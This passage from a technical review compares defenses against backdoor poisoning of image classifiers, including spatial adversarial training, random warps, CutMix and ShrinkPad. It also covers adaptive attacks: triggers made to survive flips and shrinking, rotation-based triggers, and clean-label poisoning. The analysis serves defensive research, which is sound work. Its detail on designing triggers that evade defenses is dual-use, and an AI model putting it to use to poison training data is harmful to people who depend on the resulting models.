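The first factor measures how strongly the loss depends on the pixel's brightness. It is large on any trigger that the network relies on. The second measures how fast the brightness changes as the sampling point moves sideways. Under bilinear resampling, this is the difference between two neighboring pixels, which in a black-and-white checkerboard is the whole brightness scale. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) describe the same tendency in ordinary images, where flow-field attacks are powerful along object borders and other high-contrast regions but weak on flat backgrounds.

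The outer minimization then trains the network to predict "bird" from the frog with the damaged checkerboard. Detecting crisp checkerboards does little to reduce the loss on this image. If the network starts to rely on the damaged remains, the next search can target those. At test time, the attacker adds a crisp checkerboard, which the network has had little chance to learn to associate with "bird".

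With clean labels, the bird is still recognizable after the trigger is destroyed, so destroying the trigger raises the loss less than it would with dirty labels. The search for adversarial perturbations may therefore raise the loss more by distorting the bird. But a clean-label network also relies less on the trigger, which may be why defending against the dirty-label attack required a larger spatial budget.

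This defense can only work through the poisoned images. No small warp can produce a checkerboard in the corner of a clean frog photograph that contains nothing like it, so the network never learns from clean images to ignore the trigger. Wei and colleagues' bound on the ASR does not apply, because it requires the trigger to be a permitted perturbation. The failure at a 10% dirty-label poison rate is consistent with this. Thousands of falsely labeled images push the network strongly toward using whatever remains of the checkerboard, and the clean images provide no direct counterexamples.

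Two other results fit the idea that a perturbation must damage the trigger to be useful. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues also tried perceptual adversarial training, which limits how much a perturbation changes a network's internal activations instead of the pixel values. It failed against BadNets and Label-Consistent even when combined with L∞ training, which they attribute to its inability to break up the patch. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that flipping images left to right worked against BadNets and Blended but not against Label-Consistent, whose symmetrical trigger looks the same after a flip.

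Neither result tests the conjecture directly. An experiment could train one model on poisoned images with everything warped except the trigger, and another on poisoned images with only the trigger warped. If the conjecture is right, only the second kind of training should remove the backdoor. Gao and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### A checkerboard moved by 0.4 pixels

Gao and colleagues do not state the units of their spatial budget. If coordinates run from −1 to 1, as assumed earlier, 0.025 is a shift of only 0.4 pixels on CIFAR-10.

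Take a white pixel inside a checkerboard, with value 255 and black neighbors on each side. If its sampling point moves 0.4 pixels sideways, bilinear resampling mixes 60% of the white pixel with 40% of a black one:

0.6 × 255 + 0.4 × 0 = 153

A black pixel becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 255 = 102 in the same way. The difference between the two squares shrinks from 255 to 51, which is 20% of the original.

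If the sampling point also moves 0.4 pixels vertically, four pixels contribute to each new value. The original pixel has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the horizontal and vertical neighbors have 0.24 each, and the diagonal neighbor has 0.16. In a checkerboard, the diagonal neighbor has the same color as the original pixel, so a white pixel becomes 52% white, or about 133, and a black pixel becomes 48% white, or about 122. The difference between them is about 10 brightness steps, or 4% of the original difference, whereas a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 leaves at least 94%.

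If the whole 3×3 patch moves in one direction, this calculation holds for only four of its nine pixels, because the others mix with pixels outside the patch. A flow field gives each pixel its own displacement, so all nine can move toward neighbors inside the patch and end up at 4%. The same is true of 2×2 and 5×5 checkerboards. This fits the finding that spatial training worked across patch sizes, but it also means that changing the checkerboard's size was a fairly weak test.

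A budget of 0.05 permits shifts of up to 0.8 pixels. The search can then reach a shift of exactly half a pixel, which turns the inside of the checkerboard uniformly gray.

This arithmetic is also some evidence for the assumption about units. If 0.025 were a distance in pixels, a shift along one axis would leave 95% of the contrast and a shift along both would leave 90%. L∞ training does about as little damage at budgets where the trigger survives, so the low ASR would be hard to explain.

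The calculation does not prove that a network cannot learn the remaining 4%. Networks with standard training learn Blended triggers that change each pixel by at most 25 steps. However, those triggers cover the whole image, while this one would be a difference of 10 steps over nine pixels.

### Why a wave or a faint picture survives the same shift

A checkerboard is the most fragile pattern possible under a small shift because its brightness reverses at every pixel. The effect on a regular wave depends on how quickly it varies. Let ω be the part of the wave's cycle, as an angle, that passes between one pixel and the next. A uniform sideways shift of s pixels with bilinear resampling leaves this fraction of the wave's height:

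√( (1 − s)² + s² + 2s(1 − s) cos ω )

Along one row of a checkerboard, ω is 180°, and a shift of 0.4 pixels leaves 20% of the height, as before. A wave with six cycles across 32 pixels, as Barni and colleagues used on traffic signs, has an ω of 67.5°, and the same shift horizontally leaves 84% of its height. A vertical shift doesn't change the wave because its brightness varies only from column to column.

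A flow field can move each pixel differently, so it can do somewhat more damage than a uniform shift. But at a peak of this wave, a 0.4-pixel displacement can lower the brightness by only about a quarter of the wave's height. The large shapes in the Hello Kitty picture should be similarly hard to erase, since most of their pixels have neighbors of nearly the same color.

### The untested case of a plain square

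By the same reasoning, spatial training should be less effective against a patch of one solid color. In a white 3×3 square on a black background, shifting the center pixel's sampling point by 0.4 pixels in any direction leaves that pixel white, because all its neighbors are white. A flow field can darken the outer pixels by mixing in the background, which leaves the four side pixels at 60% of their brightness and the four corner pixels at 36%. The square as a whole keeps 54% of its brightness on average, and a 5×5 square would keep 71%.

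Bigger budgets would reduce the difference. At a budget of 0.1, or 1.6 pixels under the same assumption, a flow field could replace eight of the nine pixels in a 3×3 square with background and lower the center pixel to 16%. It still couldn't move background into the middle of a 5×5 square.

These are the largest reductions that the displacement limit allows, and the actual training may achieve less. Gao and colleagues describe their spatial training as following Xiao and colleagues, whose attack includes a smoothness penalty:

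total loss = misclassification loss + 0.05 × Σ √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

The sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels p and q, and the attack minimizes the total. The penalty discourages shrinking a square, because the square's opposite sides would have to move in opposite directions, but graying out most of a checkerboard requires only a common shift.

Gao and colleagues' BadNets experiments varied the size of a checkerboard trigger but never replaced it with a plain patch. This gap matters because plain patches are easy to use in the physical world, like the yellow Post-it note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign.

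### Flow field or affine transformation

The effect spatial training can have on a patch also depends on whether the trainer searches flow fields or affine transformations, and Gao and colleagues are inconsistent about which they use. They follow Xiao and colleagues, which implies a flow field. They say they changed only the optimization method, replacing L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, with ordinary gradient steps that can run on a graphics processor.

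In the journal article, however, Gao and colleagues describe their random distortions in terms of affine parameters and mention a flow field only for their combined training method. The formula for that method has a hard limit on each displacement and no smoothness penalty. It closely resembles the formula in *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019), which also combines spatial and pixel perturbations and uses a flow field with two numbers per pixel.

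Gao and colleagues' budget is a single limit on every parameter of the warp, which fits a flow field somewhat better than an affine transformation. Jordan and colleagues also use a single limit for flow fields, on the largest displacement of any pixel coordinate, but they limit the angle, shift and scale of affine transformations separately. Their limit for flow-field attacks on CIFAR-10 was 1.6 pixels, which equals Gao and colleagues' largest budget of 0.1 if coordinates run from −1 to 1. The bound for Xiao and colleagues' attack is 0.05 in *perceptual advex* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021), the code repository for the perceptual training method that Gao and colleagues tried in their preprint. This is in the middle of Gao and colleagues' range.

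This evidence makes a flow field with normalized coordinates the more likely reading, but it is circumstantial. Gao and colleagues name a software library, AdverTorch, only for their L∞ and L2 training, and there is no known public code for their spatial training that would settle the question.

The answer makes little difference for a checkerboard. An affine transformation with a budget of 0.025 can move a patch near a corner by up to 1.2 pixels in each direction, which is more than enough to turn the inside of a checkerboard gray. It can also weaken all four copies of the patch in the Label-Consistent attack by stretching the image slightly in both directions. This moves the contents of every corner by about 0.4 pixels along both axes, which again cuts the contrast to about 4%.

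A flow field can shrink a plain square anywhere in the image, but an affine transformation mostly shifts it, with little change to its shape. If the square is flush against a corner, a shift of 1.2 pixels in both directions can leave only 36% of its area inside the image. At the center, the shift is only about 0.4 pixels and the whole square stays in view. Training a network on images with a plain square at the center would therefore show how much the choice of warp matters.

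### Independent evidence

Zhao and Wressnegger provide an independent check of the L∞ results. They adversarially trained networks with a budget of 8/255 on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. The poison rate was 10% except for the Label-Consistent attack, where they poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and all of it on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the ASR after adversarial training.

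| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Label-Consistent | 99.97% | 69.6% | 97.7% |
| Blended | 3.4% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| WaNet | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

The division between patches and whole-image triggers is as clear as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it holds with larger networks and other kinds of images. Both exceptions are on traffic signs, where L∞ training somewhat weakened the Label-Consistent attack and left more of the Blended backdoor in place.

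Zhao and Wressnegger describe Gao and colleagues' use of spatial perturbations but did not test it. To defend against patches, they instead find and remove poisoned images before adversarial training. They first train a network normally, then attack each training image with a small L∞ perturbation. Images with patch triggers tend to keep their label under this attack, while most clean images do not, so they treat images that keep their label as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, removing these images cut the share of BadNets images in the training set from 10% to 0.13%, and adversarial training on the rest brought the ASR down to 1.26% with 83.59% clean accuracy. This clean accuracy is close to what spatial training achieved in other settings, but spatial training failed at the 10% dirty-label poison rate used here.

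*GARD* (2026), a defense for models that learn to match images with text, also looks for sensitivity to patch triggers. It pastes a small square into a clean image and optimizes the square's contents to change the model's internal representation as much as possible, so it does not test warping either. The finding that spatial adversarial training removes patch backdoors has no known independent replication.

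## Random transformations and image mixing compared with worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training is slow because each gradient step in the inner search needs another forward and backward pass through the network. A ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. Warping each image at random adds almost none, so the search would be unnecessary if random warps removed patch triggers equally well.

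### Random perturbations at the same clean accuracy

In their preprint, Gao and colleagues trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, to which they applied random spatial transformations (for BadNets) or Gaussian noise (for Blended). The parameter σ sets the strength of the transformations or noise.

| Attack | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Spatial adversarial, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
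| BadNets | Random, σ = 0.05 | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| BadNets | Random, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| BadNets | Random, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| BadNets | Random, σ = 0.2 | 63.92% | 14.23% |
| Blended | L∞ adversarial, budget 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random, σ = 0.05 | 91.70% | 88.82% |
| Blended | Random, σ = 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Random, σ = 0.15 | 83.28% | 23.38% |
| Blended | Random, σ = 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

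At about 84% clean accuracy, the BadNets trigger still worked on 45% of images after random warping, but on only 3% after spatial adversarial training. For Blended, at about 87% clean accuracy, the figures were 57% and 5%.

Random warping can still remove most of the BadNets backdoor. At σ = 0.15 the ASR was 9.89%, and ordinary mistakes would account for about two points of that. However, the defense was weaker than spatial adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. Stronger warping didn't help. At σ = 0.2 clean accuracy collapsed and the ASR was slightly higher, though that small rise may be chance because there is only one figure per setting.

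The preprint doesn't compare perturbations of the same size, because σ and the adversarial budget measure different things. For the journal article, Gao and colleagues used random perturbations that raised or lowered every pixel value by exactly ε. At every budget they tried against Blended, worst-case perturbations left a much lower ASR than random ones. Random perturbations needed a budget of 16/255 to reduce clean accuracy to 87%, four times the adversarial budget that gave the same accuracy, and ASR was still 30.96%. Gaussian noise left a much higher ASR of 56.86% at similar accuracy, so the kind of randomness matters too. Against BadNets, worst-case affine warps also left a lower ASR than random ones.

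### Why the direction of a perturbation matters

For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that value. If every value may change by ε, the worst case raises the loss by

ε Σ |gᵢ|

With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. The average change is zero and its typical size is

ε √(Σ gᵢ²)

If the gradient is spread evenly over d values, a worst-case perturbation has √d times the effect of random noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. Worst-case perturbations therefore suit defense against a trigger like Blended's, which is faint but covers the whole image. Random noise pushes some pixels toward the trigger and others away from it, so a network that combines evidence from thousands of pixels can still detect the pattern.

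An affine warp has only six parameters, for which the same factor is about 2.4, so a random warp is more likely than random noise to do nearly as much damage as the worst case. The approximation is rough for warps, but it fits the table. At σ = 0.15, both random methods reduced accuracy by nearly four points more than their adversarial counterparts, and the remaining ASR was 9.89% for warps and 23.38% for noise.

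Some random warps also leave a checkerboard almost intact. A shift by a whole pixel moves the pattern without blurring it, and the random crops in Gao and colleagues' ordinary training did that without stopping the backdoor. Such crops do weaken some attacks. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found that ordinary augmentation considerably helped the defender against a small L-shaped trigger. But if random shifts are spread evenly over fractions of a pixel in both directions, about 15% of them leave the inside of a checkerboard with more than half its contrast. With 250 poisoned images, about 38 would have a fairly clear trigger in every pass through the data. A worst-case search tends to avoid those shifts, because a clear trigger keeps the loss low.

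### Mixing adversarial and random perturbations

Gao and colleagues also asked whether they could replace part of the adversarial perturbation with a random one to recover some accuracy. Their relaxed training image is

x′ = x + βu + (1 − β)v

where u is the adversarial perturbation, v is a random perturbation with the same budget, and β sets the balance. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. They applied a similar formula to spatial perturbations, and tested the two versions on dirty-label BadNets, Label-Consistent, Blended and WaNet.

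At β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and the ASR barely changed. At β = 0.6, the defense failed in most cases. Gao and colleagues conclude that a little randomness helps, and they later use β = 0.8 in their composite method.

The gain may arise simply because relaxation resembles a smaller adversarial budget, which would also raise clean accuracy. If the search pushes every pixel value to the limit, as it often does, the random part has the same sign as the adversarial part for half of the values and the opposite sign for the other half. At β = 0.9, half of the values therefore change by ε and half by 0.8ε, so the average change in the adversarial direction is 0.9ε. At β = 0.6 it is 0.6ε. Training with 0.9ε and no random part would show whether the randomness contributes anything, but Gao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

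### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup takes a weighted average of two training images and applies the same weights to their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights the labels by area. Both usually improve accuracy, so a defense built on them might not reduce it. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) reported that CutMix reduced the success rate of a 4×4 patch trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 36%, even when every image in the target class carried the patch.

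*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) extended the work and averaged its results over 20 runs. Each run measured how often the patch made the model classify images from one chosen class as the target class.

| Share of target class poisoned | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Standard | 94.3% | 45.6% |
| 10% | Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% |
| 10% | CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% |
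| 100% | Standard | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| 100% | Mixup | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| 100% | CutMix | 94.2% | 14.1% |

Against Turner and colleagues' stronger clean-label attack, mixup lowered success from 65% to 25% and CutMix to 15%.

Mixup fails when every target-class image carries the patch because averaging only fades the trigger. A patch at half strength is paired with a label that gives the target class half the weight, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix often produces pieces of target-class images without the patch, and the network has to learn what the class looks like to label them. Borgnia and colleagues give this explanation, and the recovery of clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2% supports it.

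It also suggests why the benefit might depend on clean labels. The network learns about birds from a piece of a bird photograph without the trigger, but it learns nothing useful from a piece of a frog photograph mislabeled "bird", and the trigger remains the only good predictor of the false label. When Gao and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix on BadNets, both weakened the clean-label attack, but neither gave satisfactory protection against the dirty-label one.

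The trigger's position may also matter. In Borgnia and colleagues' version of CutMix, the center of the rectangle is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, and the rectangle's share of the image area is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, before any part outside the image is cut off. The rectangle covers a pixel in the extreme corner one time in eight, compared with about one time in three for a pixel at a random position. The extended experiments placed the patch at random, so CutMix was more likely to remove it than to remove a trigger in the corner.

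Two other results show that the effect of augmentation depends on the setting. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested augmentation as a way to erase existing backdoors. After mixup, the ASR was 68.22% for BadNets and 96.20% for Trojan. After Cutout, which blanks out a random square (3×3 pixels here), it was 28.17% and 50.22%. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when it resembles the trigger. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defense for training on partly labeled data, mixup helps because the trigger survives mixing and spreads to images of other classes, which weakens its link to the target.

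Borgnia and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for mixing, based on differential privacy, which limits the influence, η, of any one training image on the result. They prove that averaging k images before adding random noise strengthens the guarantee at least k-fold. By an earlier theorem that they cite, an attacker who controls l images can't reduce a measure of their distance from their goal below e^(−lη) times its original value. For a backdoor with 250 poisoned images, even a strict η of 0.1 makes this factor about one in 70 billion. The guarantee therefore offers almost no protection at that scale and can't explain why CutMix works.

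Borgnia and colleagues also tested MaxUp, which generates several random versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it needs no gradient search over images. They used it against Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. When the attacker knew the defense, the attack succeeded 81.25% of the time after training with one random cutout per image and 20% of the time after training on the worst of four. Choosing the worst case also lowered clean accuracy from 91.64% to 86.05%, a trade-off much like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Neither paper reports MaxUp's effect on backdoors.

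### Transforming only the test image

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues leave the backdoored network unchanged and transform each image before classifying it. They had noticed that moving a BadNets trigger two or three pixels from its training position reduced its ASR from 100% to below 50%. Their first defense, Flip, mirrors the image left to right. The second, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. The table gives the ASR for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10.

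| Attack | No defense | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Label-Consistent | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

Flip lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, and four-pixel ShrinkPad lowered it by about three. The Blended trigger here was a faint 3×3 square, so these results provide little evidence about triggers that cover the whole image.

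Flip does not defend against the Label-Consistent attack because the attack's trigger, a pattern repeated in all four corners of the image, is symmetrical. ShrinkPad moves the four copies closer together, so they can no longer all be in the corners.

These figures probably overstate how well both defenses work. Li and colleagues applied random crops before they added the trigger, so it stayed in the same place throughout training. Someone who trains on a poisoned dataset would normally crop and flip images that already contain the trigger, so the network would also learn shifted and mirrored triggers. An attacker can also deliberately vary the trigger in the same way when poisoning the images.

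ShrinkPad gave worse and very uneven results in later tests against BadNets on CIFAR-10, reported in *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) and *Lite-BD* (2026).

| Test | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 94.1% → 91.4% | 1.5% |
| Chen, Shao and colleagues | 91.24% → 84.51% | 13.37% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 91.29% → 70.37% | 7.42% |
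| *Lite-BD* | 95.0% → 69.9% | 49.5% |

Chen, Shao and colleagues found that more padding lowered both the ASR and clean accuracy. This trade-off can't explain all the variation between tests, because the *Lite-BD* test has both the lowest accuracy and the highest ASR. Differences in how each group trained its backdoored network may be responsible. ShrinkPad's clear advantage is speed. It needs no retraining, and *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) measured about 3 to 5 milliseconds per image.

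## Attackers who anticipate spatial transformations

The attackers in the experiments so far chose their triggers without planning for a defense that moves pixels. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense, is a harder test. No known adaptive attack targets spatial adversarial training itself, so the evidence comes from attacks on related defenses.

### Triggers that survive movement

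Flip and ShrinkPad work because an ordinary backdoor responds to its trigger in only one place. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, point out that attackers can easily adapt once they know which transformations the defender uses. Their enhanced attack applies a random flip and then a random ShrinkPad of up to four pixels to each poisoned image, so the trigger appears in many positions during training. The table gives the ASR of the original attack, then the enhanced one, for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10.

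| Attack | No defense | Flip | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 100% | 0.8% → 100% | 1.5% → 100% |
| Blended | 100% → 100% | 0.8% → 100% | 1.8% → 99.5% |
| Label-Consistent | 98.7% → 96.4% | 98.8% → 97.3% | 4.8% → 98.7% |

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, the longer account of the same experiments, reports that these attackers poisoned a large share of the training set, 25% for BadNets and 20% for Blended. They poisoned only a quarter of one class for the Label-Consistent attack, and on a second network the enhancement lowered that attack's success rate without a defense from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues explain that a more varied trigger needs more poisoned images. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) reran the enhanced attack with 5% of the data poisoned and no defense. Its success rate was 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.3% on traffic signs, slightly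 below ordinary BadNets on both.

The experiment also gave the attacker unusual control over the training data. Li and colleagues transformed the clean training images as well as the poisoned ones, because if only the poisoned images had ShrinkPad's black border, the border itself could become a trigger. This was a sensible precaution, but an attacker who can only add poisoned images to a dataset could not take it.

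The enhanced trigger works only within the range of movement used in training. When Li and colleagues shrank test images by more than the four pixels the attacker had trained for, the ASR fell sharply. A defender can therefore defeat the attack by transforming images more than the attacker expected, but stronger shrinking lowers clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues then printed some CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger on them and photographed them from near and far. The network with the enhanced backdoor labeled every photograph they show as "deer", the target class, while the network with ordinary BadNets gave the true labels. The enhanced backdoor also worked on photographs of things unlike anything in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues show only a handful of pictures and give no success rate. Ordinary backdoors can also work in photographs, as Gu and colleagues showed with a Post-it note, so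 the test is better evidence that the enhanced backdoor is more reliable in photographs than that ordinary ones always fail there.

### Random movement and worst-case warps

A trigger that usually survives random warps may still fail under the worst one. If 5% of the permitted warps defeat the trigger on a particular image, a single random warp has a 5% chance of defeating it. A defender who tries ten random warps and keeps the most damaging one has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a perfect search always succeeds.

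Engstrom and colleagues measured the same gap for ordinary image recognition. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to three pixels, then tested the networks on random transformations and on the worst of a grid of 775 transformations.

| Training | Unmoved images | Random movement | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
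| Random movements | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten random movements | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

Training with random transformations made the network almost insensitive to random movement, but a thorough search for harmful transformations still caused errors on about 40% of images. A weaker search using gradient steps caused far fewer errors, lowering accuracy only to 85.9%. How much an attacker gains from random transformations may therefore depend on how well the defender searches.

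The enhanced attack also prepares the trigger for fewer changes than a flow field can make. If ShrinkPad shrinks and places images in whole pixels, the attack can produce at most 110 versions of an image (55 combinations of size and position, each with a mirror image). A flow field has two adjustable numbers per pixel, or 18 for a 3×3 patch alone, and each can take any value within the budget.

Varying a trigger's position does little to stop a warp from erasing it. Flip and ShrinkPad only move the trigger at test time, whereas spatial adversarial training probably blurs it in the poisoned images during training, and a flow field can do that wherever the trigger is.

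Two of Gao and colleagues' results support this reasoning. They randomly cropped and flipped images during training, so their networks were trained on the checkerboard in shifted and mirrored positions, and spatial adversarial training still removed the backdoor. It also removed the Label-Consistent backdoor, whose four-corner trigger Turner and colleagues designed to stay visible under crops and flips. Neither experiment included the shrinking used in the enhanced attack, and there is no known test of that attack against spatial adversarial training.

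### Rotations and shifts as triggers

An attacker can also make the transformation itself the trigger. In BATT, an attack by Xu and colleagues, the trigger is a 16° counterclockwise rotation or a six-pixel shift to the right. They applied it to 5% of the training images and relabeled them as the target class. They also gave every other training image a smaller random rotation of up to 10° in either direction, or a shift of up to three pixels, and kept its correct label. This teaches the network to associate only the larger movement with the target class.

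| Dataset | Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation | 90.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shift | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs | None | 97.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | Rotation | 97.3% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs | Shift | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The 5% figure understates the attacker's role, because the attacker has altered the whole training set. Angles close to 16° often activate the backdoor too, so it is imprecise. Very small rotations and shifts made poor triggers, since the network could not distinguish them from normal variation. Xu and colleagues also photographed real traffic signs with a phone. The network labeled the signs "speed limit 30" at the trigger angle and correctly at the other angles shown in the paper.

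Several methods for repairing a trained network did badly against BATT on traffic signs. Neural Attention Distillation lowered the ASR of BadNets to 0.2% but left both versions of BATT at 99.99%. Xu and colleagues did not test any form of adversarial training.

Small warps are unlikely to counter such a large movement. If the spatial budget is measured in coordinates from −1 to 1, as assumed earlier, Gao and colleagues' smallest budget allows a shift of 0.4 pixels or a rotation of about 1.4°, and their largest allows 1.6 pixels or about 5.5°. The next table compares how far the defender could move BATT's correctly labeled images toward the trigger with how far the defender could move its poisoned images back.

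| Trigger | Budget | Correctly labeled images reach | Poisoned images return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16° rotation | 0.025 | 11.4° | 14.6° |
| 16° rotation | 0.1 | 15.5° | 10.5° |
| 6-pixel shift | 0.025 | 3.4 pixels | 5.6 pixels |
| 6-pixel shift | 0.1 | 4.6 pixels | 4.4 pixels |

At the smallest budget, the two groups do not overlap, so a network can fit both and keep the backdoor. At the largest budget, they overlap widely for the rotation and barely for the shift. The conflicting labels in the overlap might weaken the rotation backdoor, but no correctly labeled image is transformed quite as far as the trigger. Spatial training did remove WaNet, but WaNet uses a much subtler warp.

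Wide random rotations are a more natural defense, because they show the network correctly labeled images at the trigger angle. *Just Rotate it* (2022), which also studied rotation triggers, found that training with random rotations of up to 45° in either direction reduced the ASR of a 30° trigger to about zero. Similar augmentation by Engstrom and colleagues, using random rotations and shifts, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by under three points. Their range would cover BATT's 16° rotation but not its six-pixel shift.

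But augmentation rotates the poisoned images too. With a 30° trigger and random rotations of up to 45°, poisoned images end up anywhere from −15° to 75°, while upright clean images never go past 45°. Between 45° and 75°, all the training images are poisoned, so the backdoor may move to those angles. *Just Rotate it* warns of such a shift, and found that too little augmentation can widen the range of angles that activate the backdoor, in one experiment from 75–110° to 60–135°. Training on small warps is a limited augmentation of this kind, so it could make a rotation backdoor easier to activate.

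### Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack

In an appendix to their preprint, Gao and colleagues tested adversarial training against an attack designed to defeat it. The poisoned images do not contain the trigger, unlike those in the patch attacks in the rest of their work. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labeled images of the target class, chosen so that a network trained on them will respond to a patch that was not in its training data.

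The attacker's problem has two levels:

min over δ of Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(δ)(xᵢ + t), y_target ), with every change in δ at most δ_max

Here δ is the set of changes to the poisoned images, t is the trigger, and θ(δ) is the parameters that adversarial training produces from the poisoned dataset. Evaluating one δ exactly would require a full training run. Gao and colleagues approximated the solution by choosing changes that affect the network's parameters much as training directly on triggered images would, and by retraining the network several times during the process. They poisoned 1% of the training set.

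| Largest change to a poisoned image | ASR, standard training | ASR, L∞ training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack had almost no effect on the adversarially trained networks. Their clean accuracy was about 85%, so ordinary mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 1.7%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because the two-level problem was too hard to optimize.

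L∞ training at 8/255 can cancel any change of up to 8/255, which covers the first two rows completely and half of the largest changes in the third. The poison may therefore have failed for the same reason that a faint Blended trigger does. If so, the result is evidence that L∞ training works against faint poison, but the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from poor optimization.

A failed attack sets only a lower limit on a network's vulnerability, because a better attack may exist. Weng and colleagues had already done better with a much simpler attack, a plain sticker. It succeeded on 88.9% of CIFAR-10 images, also with clean labels, a 1% poison rate and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Gao and colleagues' attack had the harder task of working without showing the trigger during training, but a real attacker could use the sticker.

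The results for standard training show that the method can work, because the ASR rose as the permitted changes grew, but no setting succeeded under adversarial training. Enlarging the permitted changes until the attack worked would have been a useful check. If it kept failing even with very large changes, the optimization would probably be at fault.

Gao and colleagues did not test the attack against spatial training or their composite method, so its results provide no direct evidence about either. An attacker who expects only spatial training would not need such an elaborate method, because a whole-image trigger such as Blended would be enough.

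### How researchers test backdoor defenses

Such gaps in testing are common. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from major AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). They write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses this way, which does not match their count. The count does not measure how strong the attacks were, so Gao and colleagues' preprint would be included even though its adaptive attack was weaker than a sticker attack.

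More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Most papers used three datasets. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on existing defenses, but did not test spatial adversarial training. Results varied substantially with the dataset, trigger, network and poison rate. On ImageNet, only one defense kept both high clean accuracy and an ASR near zero. They used each defense's default settings throughout, which makes the comparison fair but probably understates how well the defenses could perform with careful tuning.

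Their repeated runs are more relevant to the spatial results. They ran each defense ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. Gao and colleagues used the same poison rate in their main BadNets experiment and report only one figure per setting, so the 3.03% ASR they found after spatial training could be typical or unusually low by chance.

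### Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

The ASR measures the response to one trigger. A network might not respond to that trigger and still contain a backdoor that a different trigger can activate. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* looked for such alternative triggers in repaired networks.

The method begins by comparing a network's internal representations of clean and triggered images. If μ_clean and μ_trig are the average representations, the backdoor direction is

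d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

The search then perturbs each clean image within an L∞ limit to make the network predict the target class and push the representation along d. The table gives the attack success rate on repaired CIFAR-10 networks for the original trigger and then for the alternative ones. BAN, one of the two repair methods, fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons.

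| Attack | After BAN | After Neural Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7%, 80.9% | 8.9%, 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4%, 87.5% | 7.9%, 79.1% |
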